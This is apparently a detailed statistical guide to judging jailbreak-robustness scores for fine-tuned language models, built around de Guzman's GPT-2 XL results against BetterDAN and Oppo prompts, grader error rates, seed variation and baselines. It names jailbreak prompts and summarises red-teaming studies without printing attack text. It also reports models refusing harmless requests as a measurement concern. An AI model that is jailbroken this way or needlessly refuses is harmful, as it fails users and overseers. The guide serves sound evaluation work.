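| The number of different harmful requests | Not stated; the prompts show one, plus one in the reworded test |
| Tries per prompt and sampling settings | 500 tries at temperature 0.70 |
| The grading rule, including unclear responses | No |
| Who graded, and how often a second grader agreed | No second grader mentioned |
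| All the responses | At least the original model's 500 to BetterDAN |
| The original model's score on the same test | Responses to BetterDAN, but no score |
| A control fine-tuned on ordinary text | No |
| The number of training runs, and the reason for choosing this one | No |
| Equal tests of any models used for comparison | No, only examples |
| Performance on harmless requests | 35 questions and some sample answers |
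| Results that went badly | Yes |

Most of these items take the developer almost no effort to provide. A developer can describe a grading rule in a few lines, as Stanford AIMS Lab does for StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark whose grader works much like the one Nguyen and colleagues used. Stating the number of training runs takes one sentence. Only the controls and the comparison models require much extra computing, and a developer who can't run them can still avoid claims that depend on them.

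The developer should also put the main results on the page where people download the model. The card for de Guzman's finished model, *RLLMv3.2 10*, mainly links to his posts, so someone who finds the model there has to follow a link to learn about the 33.4%.

### Working with a missing item

A score can still be useful when an item is missing, and the omission isn't evidence that the developer is hiding something. A reader should list the item's plausible values, work out the score for each, and report the range, rather than assume the most convenient value. The gap doesn't matter for a claim that holds across the whole range, but a claim that holds only at one end remains unproven until someone supplies the missing information.

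Take the missing grading rule. Suppose that 150 of the 1,500 responses were unclear. If de Guzman counted them all as defences, a stricter grader who counted them as successful attacks would get

$$\frac{1{,}017 - 150}{1{,}500} = 57.8\%$$

A more lenient grader who instead counted them all as successful attacks would get 77.8%. The 150 is hypothetical, and a reader with access to the responses could estimate the real number by reading a random sample.

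The narrow choice of questions makes a larger difference. Let $w$ be the share of attacks that ask for something offensive, and suppose the rest ask whether the model will kill humans. Using the two rates that de Guzman measured, the expected defence rate is

$$67.8\% \times (1 - w) + 33.4\% \times w$$

This gives 50.6% for an even mix. If a tenth of the responses to each question were also unclear, the defence rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 78%. That range covers only two questions, and the model might do better or worse on others, so 67.8% is not a good estimate of how the model handles jailbreaks in general.

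Fine-tuning added 67.8 percentage points if the original GPT-2 XL defended 0% of the time, and 27.8 points if it defended 40% of the time, perhaps because some of its rambling replies counted as harmless. The training looks helpful on these prompts in either case. But a control fine-tuned on ordinary text might score close to zero or close to 68%, so the special datasets could account for nearly all of the gain over the original model or for none of it.

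For the larger models, one successful attack shows only that the defence rate was below 100%. A model that resisted 95% of attempts could have produced the same example as one that resisted 5%, so the examples can't show whether de Guzman's model did better or worse.

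## How much random variation a score carries

Even if a write-up is complete, its robustness score would change if the developer repeated the work. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a second batch of responses to the same prompts would give a slightly different defence rate. The developer would also write different prompts. Training on the same data with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, would produce a slightly different model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the terms "prediction noise" for variation between responses and "data noise" for variation between sets of questions. A published margin of error may account for only one of these.

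### Variation between responses

De Guzman's February 2024 report gives no margin of error for its 67.8%, but a reader can work one out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. When each response counts as either a defence or a failure, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the defence rate and $n$ is the number of responses. The standard error is roughly how far the score will typically fall from the rate that an unlimited number of responses would give. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 1,017 defences in 1,500 attempts, that gives

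$$67.8\% \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.678 \times 0.322}{1{,}500}} = 67.8\% \pm 2.4 \text{ points}$$

or about 65.4% to 70.2%. If de Guzman kept collecting fresh batches of 1,500 responses to the same three prompts, about 95% of the intervals he calculated this way would contain the model's true rate on those prompts.

This kind of variation matters more when a developer sends each prompt only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a language-model grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 answers, the label changed for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Across the five answers at a temperature of 0.7, the setting de Guzman used, it changed for 11% to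 20%. Some labels changed even at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent grading.

Because of these changes, a single response is weak evidence about a single prompt. De Guzman avoided that problem by collecting 500 responses to each prompt. Many of the changes cancel out in an average, so they don't mean that a defence rate could be wrong by 20 points.

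### Variation between prompts

The interval from 65.4% to 70.2% describes only de Guzman's three prompts, because all 1,500 responses came from them. If he had collected 15,000 responses to the same prompts, the interval would have shrunk to about 67.1% to 68.5%, but a reader would know no more about how the model handles a fourth prompt. When he tried a fourth, by changing the ending of the Oppo prompt, the defence rate was 33.4%, which is 32 points below the bottom of the interval.

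A reader who wants to know about other prompts should treat each prompt's defence rate as one observation. De Guzman's four rates are 68.8%, 67.0%, 67.6% and 33.4%. Their mean is 59.2%, and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread, is 17.2 points. Four numbers give only a rough idea of how much prompts vary, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18:

$$59.2\% \pm 3.18 \times \frac{17.2}{\sqrt{4}} = 59.2\% \pm 27.4 \text{ points}$$

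The interval now runs from roughly 32% to 87%. It is more than ten times as wide as the first, although it is based on more data.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the formula assumes that the four prompts were drawn at random from a larger collection. De Guzman instead picked three popular jailbreaks and made the fourth by altering the third. The formula also works best when the rates are spread fairly evenly around their mean, but here three are almost the same and one is far from the others. The true uncertainty could therefore be larger or smaller. Still, 32% to 87% is a better answer than 65.4% to 70.2% for someone asking how the model would do against a new jailbreak.

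Without the reworded prompt, the same method would have missed the problem, because the other three rates are close together. Treating them as three observations gives an interval of about 65.5% to 70.1%, almost the same as the original one. All three prompts end with the same question, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the rate would be for prompts that ask for something else.

#### The design effect

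Statisticians call groups of related observations clusters. The usual way to express how much information clustering costs is the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses to each prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0, the model is equally likely to fail on every prompt, and 500 responses to one prompt are as informative as one response to each of 500 prompts. If $\rho$ is 1, the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, so responses after the first to each prompt add no information. The design effect is the factor by which clustering responses by prompt multiplies the variance of the score (the square of its standard error). Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

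Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when $m$ is large. With 500 responses per prompt and a $\rho$ of 0.01, the design effect is about 6, so 1,500 responses are worth about 250 independent ones. If de Guzman also collected 500 responses to the reworded prompt, his four rates imply a $\rho$ of about 0.12 and a design effect of about 60. His 2,000 responses would then be worth about 33 independent ones. On that estimate, he would have learned more about jailbreaks in general by sending 50 different prompts once each.

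Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a test that contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave one model's score a standard error of 0.86 points. But a model that fails a question in French will probably also fail it in German, and accounting for this raised the standard error to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

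Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as separate questions, which is how the 65.4% to 70.2% interval was calculated. It is better to average the answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle to paraphrases. Its method draws whole questions at random, each with all its paraphrases, and recalculates the result for every draw. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If so, the correct margins would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the published ones.

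### When the developer reports no failures

The usual formula for the standard error does not work when a developer reports a defence rate of 100%. Setting $p = 1$ gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. A developer who saw no successful attacks in 20 attempts would get the same margin of error as one who saw none in 20,000.

The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If none of $n$ independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. To see why, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that all $n$ fail is $(1-p)^n$, and the highest rate that a reader can't rule out at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

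$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 50 attempts with no successes, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. After 1,500 attempts with no successes, the upper limit would be 0.2%.

The rule requires independent attempts, so clustering matters here too. Suppose de Guzman's model had defended against all 1,500 attempts. A reader could then say that those three prompts almost never work. But if some jailbreaks nearly always work on a model and others nearly never do, he would in effect have tested only three jailbreaks and found that none worked. With so few, the exact formula is better than the shortcut, and it gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of similar jailbreaks that work. Repeating a prompt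 at temperature zero adds even less information, because the model will give almost the same response every time.

### Variation between training runs

Whether the training seed matters depends on the claim. It doesn't matter to someone who plans to download GPT2XL_RLLMv3, because that model's weights won't change. But anyone who trains a model with de Guzman's method will get a different model from the one he tested. A score from one model can't show how much such models differ, however many responses and prompts the developer uses.

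Fraser and colleagues measured this variation by fine-tuning the same models repeatedly with different random seeds. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two datasets of everyday instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with five runs for each combination of model and dataset. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They saved a checkpoint after each of the five passes through the data in every run, for a total of 100 checkpoints. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which would account for the other 50 of their 150 checkpoints.

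Fraser and colleagues then put 440 harmful requests to every checkpoint, ten from each of 44 categories, without any jailbreak. A model's harmfulness score was the share of requests that an automatic grader judged it to have fulfilled. For some of the models, they also ran the whole test five times at a temperature of 0.7 without changing the weights. The scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. They concluded that random variation between runs could change how a researcher interprets the result.

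Changing the training seed added further variation. The largest gap was for the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A developer who trained only one model could therefore have reported a defence rate anywhere from 18% to 27% for the same recipe. Chance in the responses probably explains some of this gap. But with 440 requests, chance alone would typically spread five scores over less than five percentage points, so the seed probably matters too. Most recipes should vary less than this one.

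Changing the seed did not alter the main finding that both open models became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning on either dataset. Smaller effects were less certain. The Llama models gave more harmful answers at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have concluded the opposite. The tests used small models and plain requests in English, so the amount of variation could differ for larger models or for jailbreaks.

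Two later papers suggest that the seed often matters less than in that extreme case, though not for every measure. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but the rate of needless refusals on one test of harmless requests differed by as much as 8 points. A developer therefore can't infer from one stable measure that the others are stable too.

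Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the larger experiment, reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets, all pretrained separately. Pretraining is the long first round of training on text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

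The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance between models in how often the jailbreaks succeeded, the particular pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the safety examples explained the remaining 19%. A single model's average typically differed by 3.44 points from the average for models with the same pretraining data. If the same shares of variance apply to that difference, changing only the order of the safety examples would shift a model's average by about 2 points.

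Chang and colleagues also found that two models from the same pretraining run mostly failed on the same jailbreak prompts (a correlation of 0.984), but the correlation dropped to 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that didn't. A developer's result for the strongest attack may therefore not apply to another model, even one with the same training data. The models in this study had at most 1 billion weights, so it isn't clear whether this holds for much larger ones.

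The choice of starting model is therefore another source of variation for de Guzman's method. He also used his ten datasets on two other small models, Phi-1.5 and Falcon-RW-1B, but the 67.8% comes from GPT-2 XL alone.

### Does the order of training matter?

De Guzman's most ambitious claim is that the order of the training datasets affects how well the model resists jailbreaks. He tested this in *Can RLLMv3′s ability to defend against jailbreaks be attributed to datasets...* by training a new model, RLLMv7, on the same ten datasets, with the first two, the stories about the evil AI, moved to fourth and fifth place. He expected RLLMv7 to resist jailbreaks better, but it did worse. The table also includes RLLMv10, his later model with 167 extra stories.

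| Model | Order of the datasets | BetterDAN | Reworded Oppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLLMv3 | Original | 344 of 500 (68.8%) | 33.4%, no count given |
| RLLMv7 | First two moved to fourth and fifth | 104 of 200 (52.0%) | 29 of 200 (14.5%) |
| RLLMv10 | Original, with extra stories | 135 of 200 (67.5%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

The 52% comes from 200 responses and the 68.8% from 500. The standard error of the gap between them is

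$$\sqrt{\frac{0.688 \times 0.312}{500} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{200}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

The gap is 16.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 25. If both models had the same true defence rate on BetterDAN, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 10,000 tests. So the two models almost certainly differ on this prompt, as long as de Guzman graded both sets of responses the same way. With 500 responses from each model, the interval would have been about 11 to 23 points.

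That doesn't show that the order caused the difference, because he trained only one model in each order, and two training runs can also differ by chance. *The Question That Changes Everything*, the commentary on his website, claims that "the only variable is the position" of the stories, but that wouldn't be true even if both runs used the same seed. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the new models' weaknesses matched those of the original only slightly better than they would have with a different seed.

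How much chance variation would it take to explain the gap? Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the defence rate on BetterDAN among models trained with the same recipe. If order made no difference, the gap between two single models would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + 4.1^2}$$

A gap of 16.8 points would be within the usual 95% range if $\sigma$ were about 5.3 points or more. The nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found among five models suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the result from Chang and colleagues suggests about 2. By either estimate, the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. But both estimates are for averages over hundreds or thousands of prompts, and a model's defence rate on a single prompt probably varies more.

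De Guzman's results give mixed evidence about how much scores vary by chance. RLLMv3 and RLLMv10 had the same order and nearly the same score on BetterDAN, which suggests that chance variation on that prompt is small. But on the reworded Oppo prompt, their scores differed by 24.1 points, more than the 18.9-point gap attributed to order on the website. Either 167 extra stories made a very large difference, or scores on that prompt vary a great deal from one training run to the next. RLLMv7's lower scores on both prompts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a single unlucky training run could have lowered both.

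Training several models in each order would help distinguish these explanations. If order made no difference, one model would still score higher than the other with only one model per order, but with four per order, the chance that all four from one order would outscore all four from the other is only 2 in 70, or about 3%.

Even a clear result would not prove that the evil-AI stories need to come first. Moving them to fourth and fifth place also moved three other datasets to the front, and starting with those might have weakened the model. De Guzman would need to try other orders to find out. He also came up with his explanation after seeing the result, which was the opposite of what he had predicted.

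The website also reads too much into the small difference on BetterDAN. *The Question*, its page on RLLMv10, treats the scores of 68.8% and 67.5% as the first evidence of a "performance plateau", where more stories of the same kind stop helping. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 6, before allowing for variation between training runs. The extra stories could have helped or hurt by several points without this test detecting it.

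## Whether the grading can be trusted

A margin of error allows for chance, but not for mistakes by the grader. If a grader marks one defence in ten as a successful attack, collecting more responses will narrow the margin of error but won't correct the score, because the grader will keep making the same mistake.

Two figures describe how often a grader errs. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failed. Low sensitivity makes a model look more robust than it is, and low specificity makes it look less robust.

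### How graders go wrong

The keyword rule, the grader that needs the least computation, counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. The keyword rule counts the joke as a success and would do the same with gibberish. It can also miss a successful attack when the response opens with an apology and then complies.

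A language-model grader can recognise a joke, but its verdict depends on its instructions and the information it is given. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists known weaknesses of such graders, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and a bias towards long answers. The paper's free tool tests graders for such problems.

Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic graders on the same 1,040 responses, which came from two Llama models under one type of attack. The first author also labelled every response using a written rule and found 48 successful attacks. The table shows error rates, calculated from the paper's counts, for four of the graders, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and a classifier from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

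| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 98% | 6.3% |
| Keyword rule | 85% | 97% | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 99% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 95% | 5.6% |
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |

Of these four graders, OpenAI Moderation came closest to the human figure, but only because its errors nearly cancelled out. It missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 45 other responses. Many of those 45 were refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. The filter received only the response, not the request, and apparently flagged these refusals because they mentioned bombs.

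The choice of grader can also reverse a comparison. By the human labels, the attack succeeded about equally often on the two models (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench classifier put the older model's rate at more than twice the newer one's, while OpenAI Moderation put the newer model's rate at more than twice the older one's. The cutoff for counting an attack as successful matters too. With one grader that scored responses from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

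People make mistakes too, and they often disagree about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Their reference labels come from one person, so the sensitivities in the table measure agreement with her rule. Two raters labelled 240 responses in the human check for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), and after they settled their disagreements, 108 responses were still labelled ambiguous or partial. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic graders had disagreed, so an ordinary test should contain fewer such cases.

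A written rule helps with borderline responses, but many researchers don't write one. Of the 76 papers on adversarial testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

### When the developer grades by hand

A developer who grades by hand usually knows which model wrote each response, as de Guzman presumably did. That knowledge can affect how the developer grades borderline cases, even when trying to be fair. For example, the developer may read a vague reply as a polite refusal if the fine-tuned model wrote it, but as a failure if the original model did.

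Clinical trials have the same problem when the person judging a patient's recovery knows who received the treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, cites a study of yes-or-no outcomes that required judgement. Trials whose assessors knew the treatment had odds ratios 0.64 times those of trials with blinded assessors. A bias of that size would make a useless treatment appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 36%. The difference was negligible in an analysis that combined subjective outcomes with objective ones, such as death. Deciding whether a garbled reply is a defence is a subjective judgement.

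A reader can't correct for bias in a hand-graded score by subtracting a fixed amount. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but that the direction and size of the bias are unpredictable. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that no analysis can reliably remove such bias afterwards. But a developer who saved the responses can have someone else regrade them without knowing which model wrote them, an option that trials often lack.

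### Correcting the score for grader errors

If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, a reader can estimate the true attack success rate from the observed one. A grader flags real successes at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags defences at a rate of one minus its specificity. The observed rate is therefore

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

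Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

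De Guzman's defence rate of 67.8% corresponds to an observed attack success rate of 32.2%. Nobody has measured the error rates of his grading, so the ones below are invented to show how the correction works. A strict grader with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98 would miss many successes:

$$\frac{0.322 + 0.98 - 1}{0.60 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.302}{0.58} \approx 52\%$$

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 would flag too many defences:

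$$\frac{0.322 + 0.85 - 1}{0.95 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.172}{0.80} = 21.5\%$$

The same published score could therefore mean a true defence rate of about 48% or 78.5%. The strict grader is plausible, since the HarmBench classifier had similar sensitivity and specificity in Wan and colleagues' test.

The direction of the error depends on the model as well as the grader. Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below

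$$\frac{1 - \text{specificity}}{(1 - \text{specificity}) + (1 - \text{sensitivity})}$$

and too low whenever it is above. For the strict grader this threshold is about 5%, and for the other it is 75%. Any grader that sometimes flags a defence will give a nonzero attack success rate to a model that never fails. Grader errors also shrink the differences between models. If the strict grader is equally accurate on two models, it will reduce a true gap of 20 points to an observed gap of 11.6.

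The correction is unreliable when a grader is little better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero and small errors in the estimated sensitivity or specificity become very large errors in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator for each model, because the same grader can be much better at judging one model than another. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In his case study, applying the grader's error rates on one model to both could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Error rates measured on the original model may therefore not apply after fine-tuning, which may have changed how the model writes.

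### Measuring the error rates

To measure an automatic grader's error rates, the developer needs a sample of responses with trustworthy human labels. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a good procedure. Two raters labelled 300 responses independently and in different orders, seeing only the request and the response. On the 97 responses with stored verdicts, the main automatic grader agreed with the raters' consensus 94.8% of the time. All five errors were false alarms, so the grader had somewhat overstated the success of the attacks.

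A small project can do much the same:

1. Mix responses from the fine-tuned model, the original and any control models, then remove the model names and shuffle them.
2. Give two people a written grading rule and have them label the responses separately.
3. Record how often they agree before they discuss anything, then settle the disagreements or bring in a third person.
4. Compare the final labels with the grader's verdicts, separately for each model.

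If the developer graded the original test by hand, the two raters should be other people, because the developer's grading errors are the ones being measured. Blinding may still be imperfect, since anyone who knows the project can recognize a model that keeps calling itself "Aligned AI". It is therefore better to use raters who don't know the project.

The usual measure of agreement between raters is Cohen's kappa,

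$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of responses on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Raw agreement can be misleading when successful attacks are rare. In the data from Wan and colleagues, a grader that called every response a defence would agree with the human labels 95% of the time while finding no successes. Its kappa would be 0. OpenAI Moderation agreed 92% of the time and had a kappa of 0.21.

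A grader can agree closely with human scores and still have a bias that affects the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student compares two versions of a writing assistant, one of which gives shorter answers. The grader agrees closely with human scores overall (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it scores long answers too highly, so it finds no difference between the versions. After a correction based on a human-labelled sample, the version with shorter answers scores higher. A grader could also be accurate on average but favour the style that a fine-tuned model has learned.

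#### Choosing the sample

The developer can sample at random from all the responses, but if successes are rare, the sample will contain too few to estimate sensitivity. A common solution is to draw equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses. The calculation must then account for this sampling method.

Suppose a grader flagged 483 of 1,500 responses, and blind raters check 100 of the flagged ones and 100 of the others. They find real successes in 60 of the flagged responses and 4 of the unflagged ones. The estimated true rate is

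$$0.322 \times 0.60 + 0.678 \times 0.04 \approx 22\%$$

with a margin of about four points either side. This needs no separate estimate of sensitivity or specificity. A developer who instead calculated sensitivity directly from the sample (60 out of 64) and specificity likewise (96 out of 136), then put both into the correction formula, would get a true rate of about 4%. The mistake comes from treating the sample as typical, although half of it consists of flagged responses and only a third of the full set does.

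Published error rates can also have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which is the 26 violations its grader missed divided by all 270 responses in the human check. Its other figures imply that about 194 of those responses were real violations, so the grader missed about 13% of them.

The labelling is manageable for one project. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 human-labelled responses would make the interval 10 percentage points wide for a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. This assumes an observed rate of 30% and a very large test. A more accurate grader would need fewer labelled responses.

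### Graders and successful attacks

Most graders score well in their makers' first tests, but attacks can produce odd or distorted text that the graders were not built to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how much this matters, using 100 requests from HarmBench and five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers kept only the responses that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. Human labellers then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a 3 or above as harmful.

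The labellers judged only 22% of the flagged responses (1,437) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts and its description of the ratings support 22%.) The researchers then tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Combining the graders didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

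The error rate of about half applies only to responses that at least one grader flagged as suspicious, not to all responses. The researchers left out everything that the first grader had passed as safe, including most of the plain refusals that any grader would get right. In the study by Wan and colleagues, which kept the easy cases, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. However, the flagged responses largely determine an attack success rate.

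The researchers corrected the published success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful. This lowered several rates considerably. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack sends each request up to 10,000 times with small random changes and is scored as successful if any response is flagged. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will produce about ten false alarms in 10,000 tries, even against a model that never complies.

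Multiplying by precision can only lower a success rate, because it removes false alarms without adding back the successes the grader missed. For the invented strict grader above, this correction would lower 32.2% to about 31%, although the true rate is 52%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't estimate how many successes its first grader missed, because nobody labelled the responses the grader had passed.

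Other graders err in the opposite direction. In the human check for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which used responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the automatic grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of defences but missed 23.6% of successful attacks. A reader who knows only that a language model graded the responses therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. False alarms are a particular concern when an attack gets many tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request before concluding that the attack worked.

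### When a model is too weak to be harmful

When a small model can't follow a request, as may have happened with the BetterDAN prompt, many graders count the failure as a successful defence. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) describes the same problem in models that take sound and images. A grader rated responses as safe when the models had misunderstood the question.

Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models, including the original GPT-2 XL that de Guzman started from. A language-model grader judged 9% of GPT-2 XL's responses to 400 HarmBench requests harmful and 22% safe refusals. The other 69% were neither, which on this benchmark means that the model didn't comply but didn't explicitly refuse. The defence rate depends almost entirely on how the developer counts those responses.

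| Treatment of ambiguous responses | Defence rate of the original GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|
| Count as defences | 91% |
| Leave out | 71% |
| Count as half a defence | 56% |
| Count as failures | 22% |

A model with no safety training can thus appear to resist 91% of harmful requests. The baseline of roughly 0% on de Guzman's website comes from different prompts, and it may also reflect a different grading rule.

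Weaker models can look safer still. GPT-2 Small, with less than a tenth as many weights, gave harmful responses to only 1% of the HarmBench requests, but 86% of its responses were ambiguous. Fine-tuning that damages a model's ability to answer could raise its defence rate in the same way. Shaik and colleagues recommend publishing the share of ambiguous responses with the score. They had no human labels, so they couldn't tell how many of the ambiguous responses were nonsense and how many were mild or partial answers.

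Incoherent output can also make a model look less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on each of five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets, covering subjects such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science, had answers that a program could check. The researchers measured accuracy on those four, then put 1,840 safety questions to the models and had Llama Guard 3 grade the responses.

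The models trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions sometimes answered the safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. After training on the multiple-choice questions, the most accurate version of one 8-billion-parameter model had a harmfulness rate of 36%, up from 7%. Some of that increase probably reflects lost coherence rather than a greater tendency to help with harm.

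The choice of safety questions could also reverse the result. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics was safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. A second grader, which checked whether the model had complied, mostly gave higher rates than Llama Guard, because a model can answer a harmful request without saying anything harmful.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that researchers choose their training settings by how well the model learns its intended task, and only then measure safety. Otherwise a developer could report a robustness score for a version that nobody would use. They also recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. High perplexity suggests that the responses may be gibberish. But this check is only partial, because a reply can be fluent without answering the question,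 as with the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL's "Glad to be of service."

A more direct check is to put harmless requests inside the same jailbreak prompts. If the model can't answer a simple question about cooking when told to play a character, its failure to answer a harmful question in that format is weak evidence of a defence.

### Refusals the original model would have made anyway

Even with perfect grading, a defence rate doesn't show how much the developer's method contributed. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied this problem in guardrails, separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model. Either the guardrail or the model can refuse a harmful request, but published scores usually combine both kinds of refusal. Zhang and colleagues separated them by counting the guardrail's fixed refusal message, which the model never writes.

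Zhang and colleagues tested one text-only guardrail with two models that accept images, using 100 harmful requests in each condition. When they disguised the requests as code or formal logic, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. When they sent the requests as images, the guardrail blocked none. When they gave the guardrail the original request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 and accounted for 99% of the refusals. A real guardrail would never receive that text, but they found that common testing code makes it easy for testers to supply it by accident.

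A guardrail's share of the refusals can overstate its benefit, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests by itself. To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues also ran the models without the guardrail. Adding the guardrail reduced the attack success rate by 9 to 20 points with the disguised requests, and by 38 to 59 points when it could read the original requests.

Fine-tuning makes the unprotected baseline even more necessary. A developer can count a guardrail's refusals separately, but a fine-tuned model produces every response itself, so one refusal doesn't show whether the new training caused it. The developer has to run the original model on the same requests, with the same system prompt, settings, number of tries and grader, and subtract its defence rate from the fine-tuned model's. With one try per request, the developer should also report how many requests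 changed in each direction. A gain of eight requests out of 100 could mean eight new defences and no losses, or 20 new defences and 12 new failures, which would worry anyone who cares about the kinds of request the model used to refuse.

Developers also need to test both models on a matching set of harmless requests. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one combination of model and defence had the best safety score in its group but refused at least 74% of harmless requests. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's defence rate from 40% to 70%, but the share of harmless requests it answers properly when they are placed in the same jailbreak prompts falls from 80% to 45%. Much of the apparent gain may then come from the model becoming worse at following any instruction in that format.

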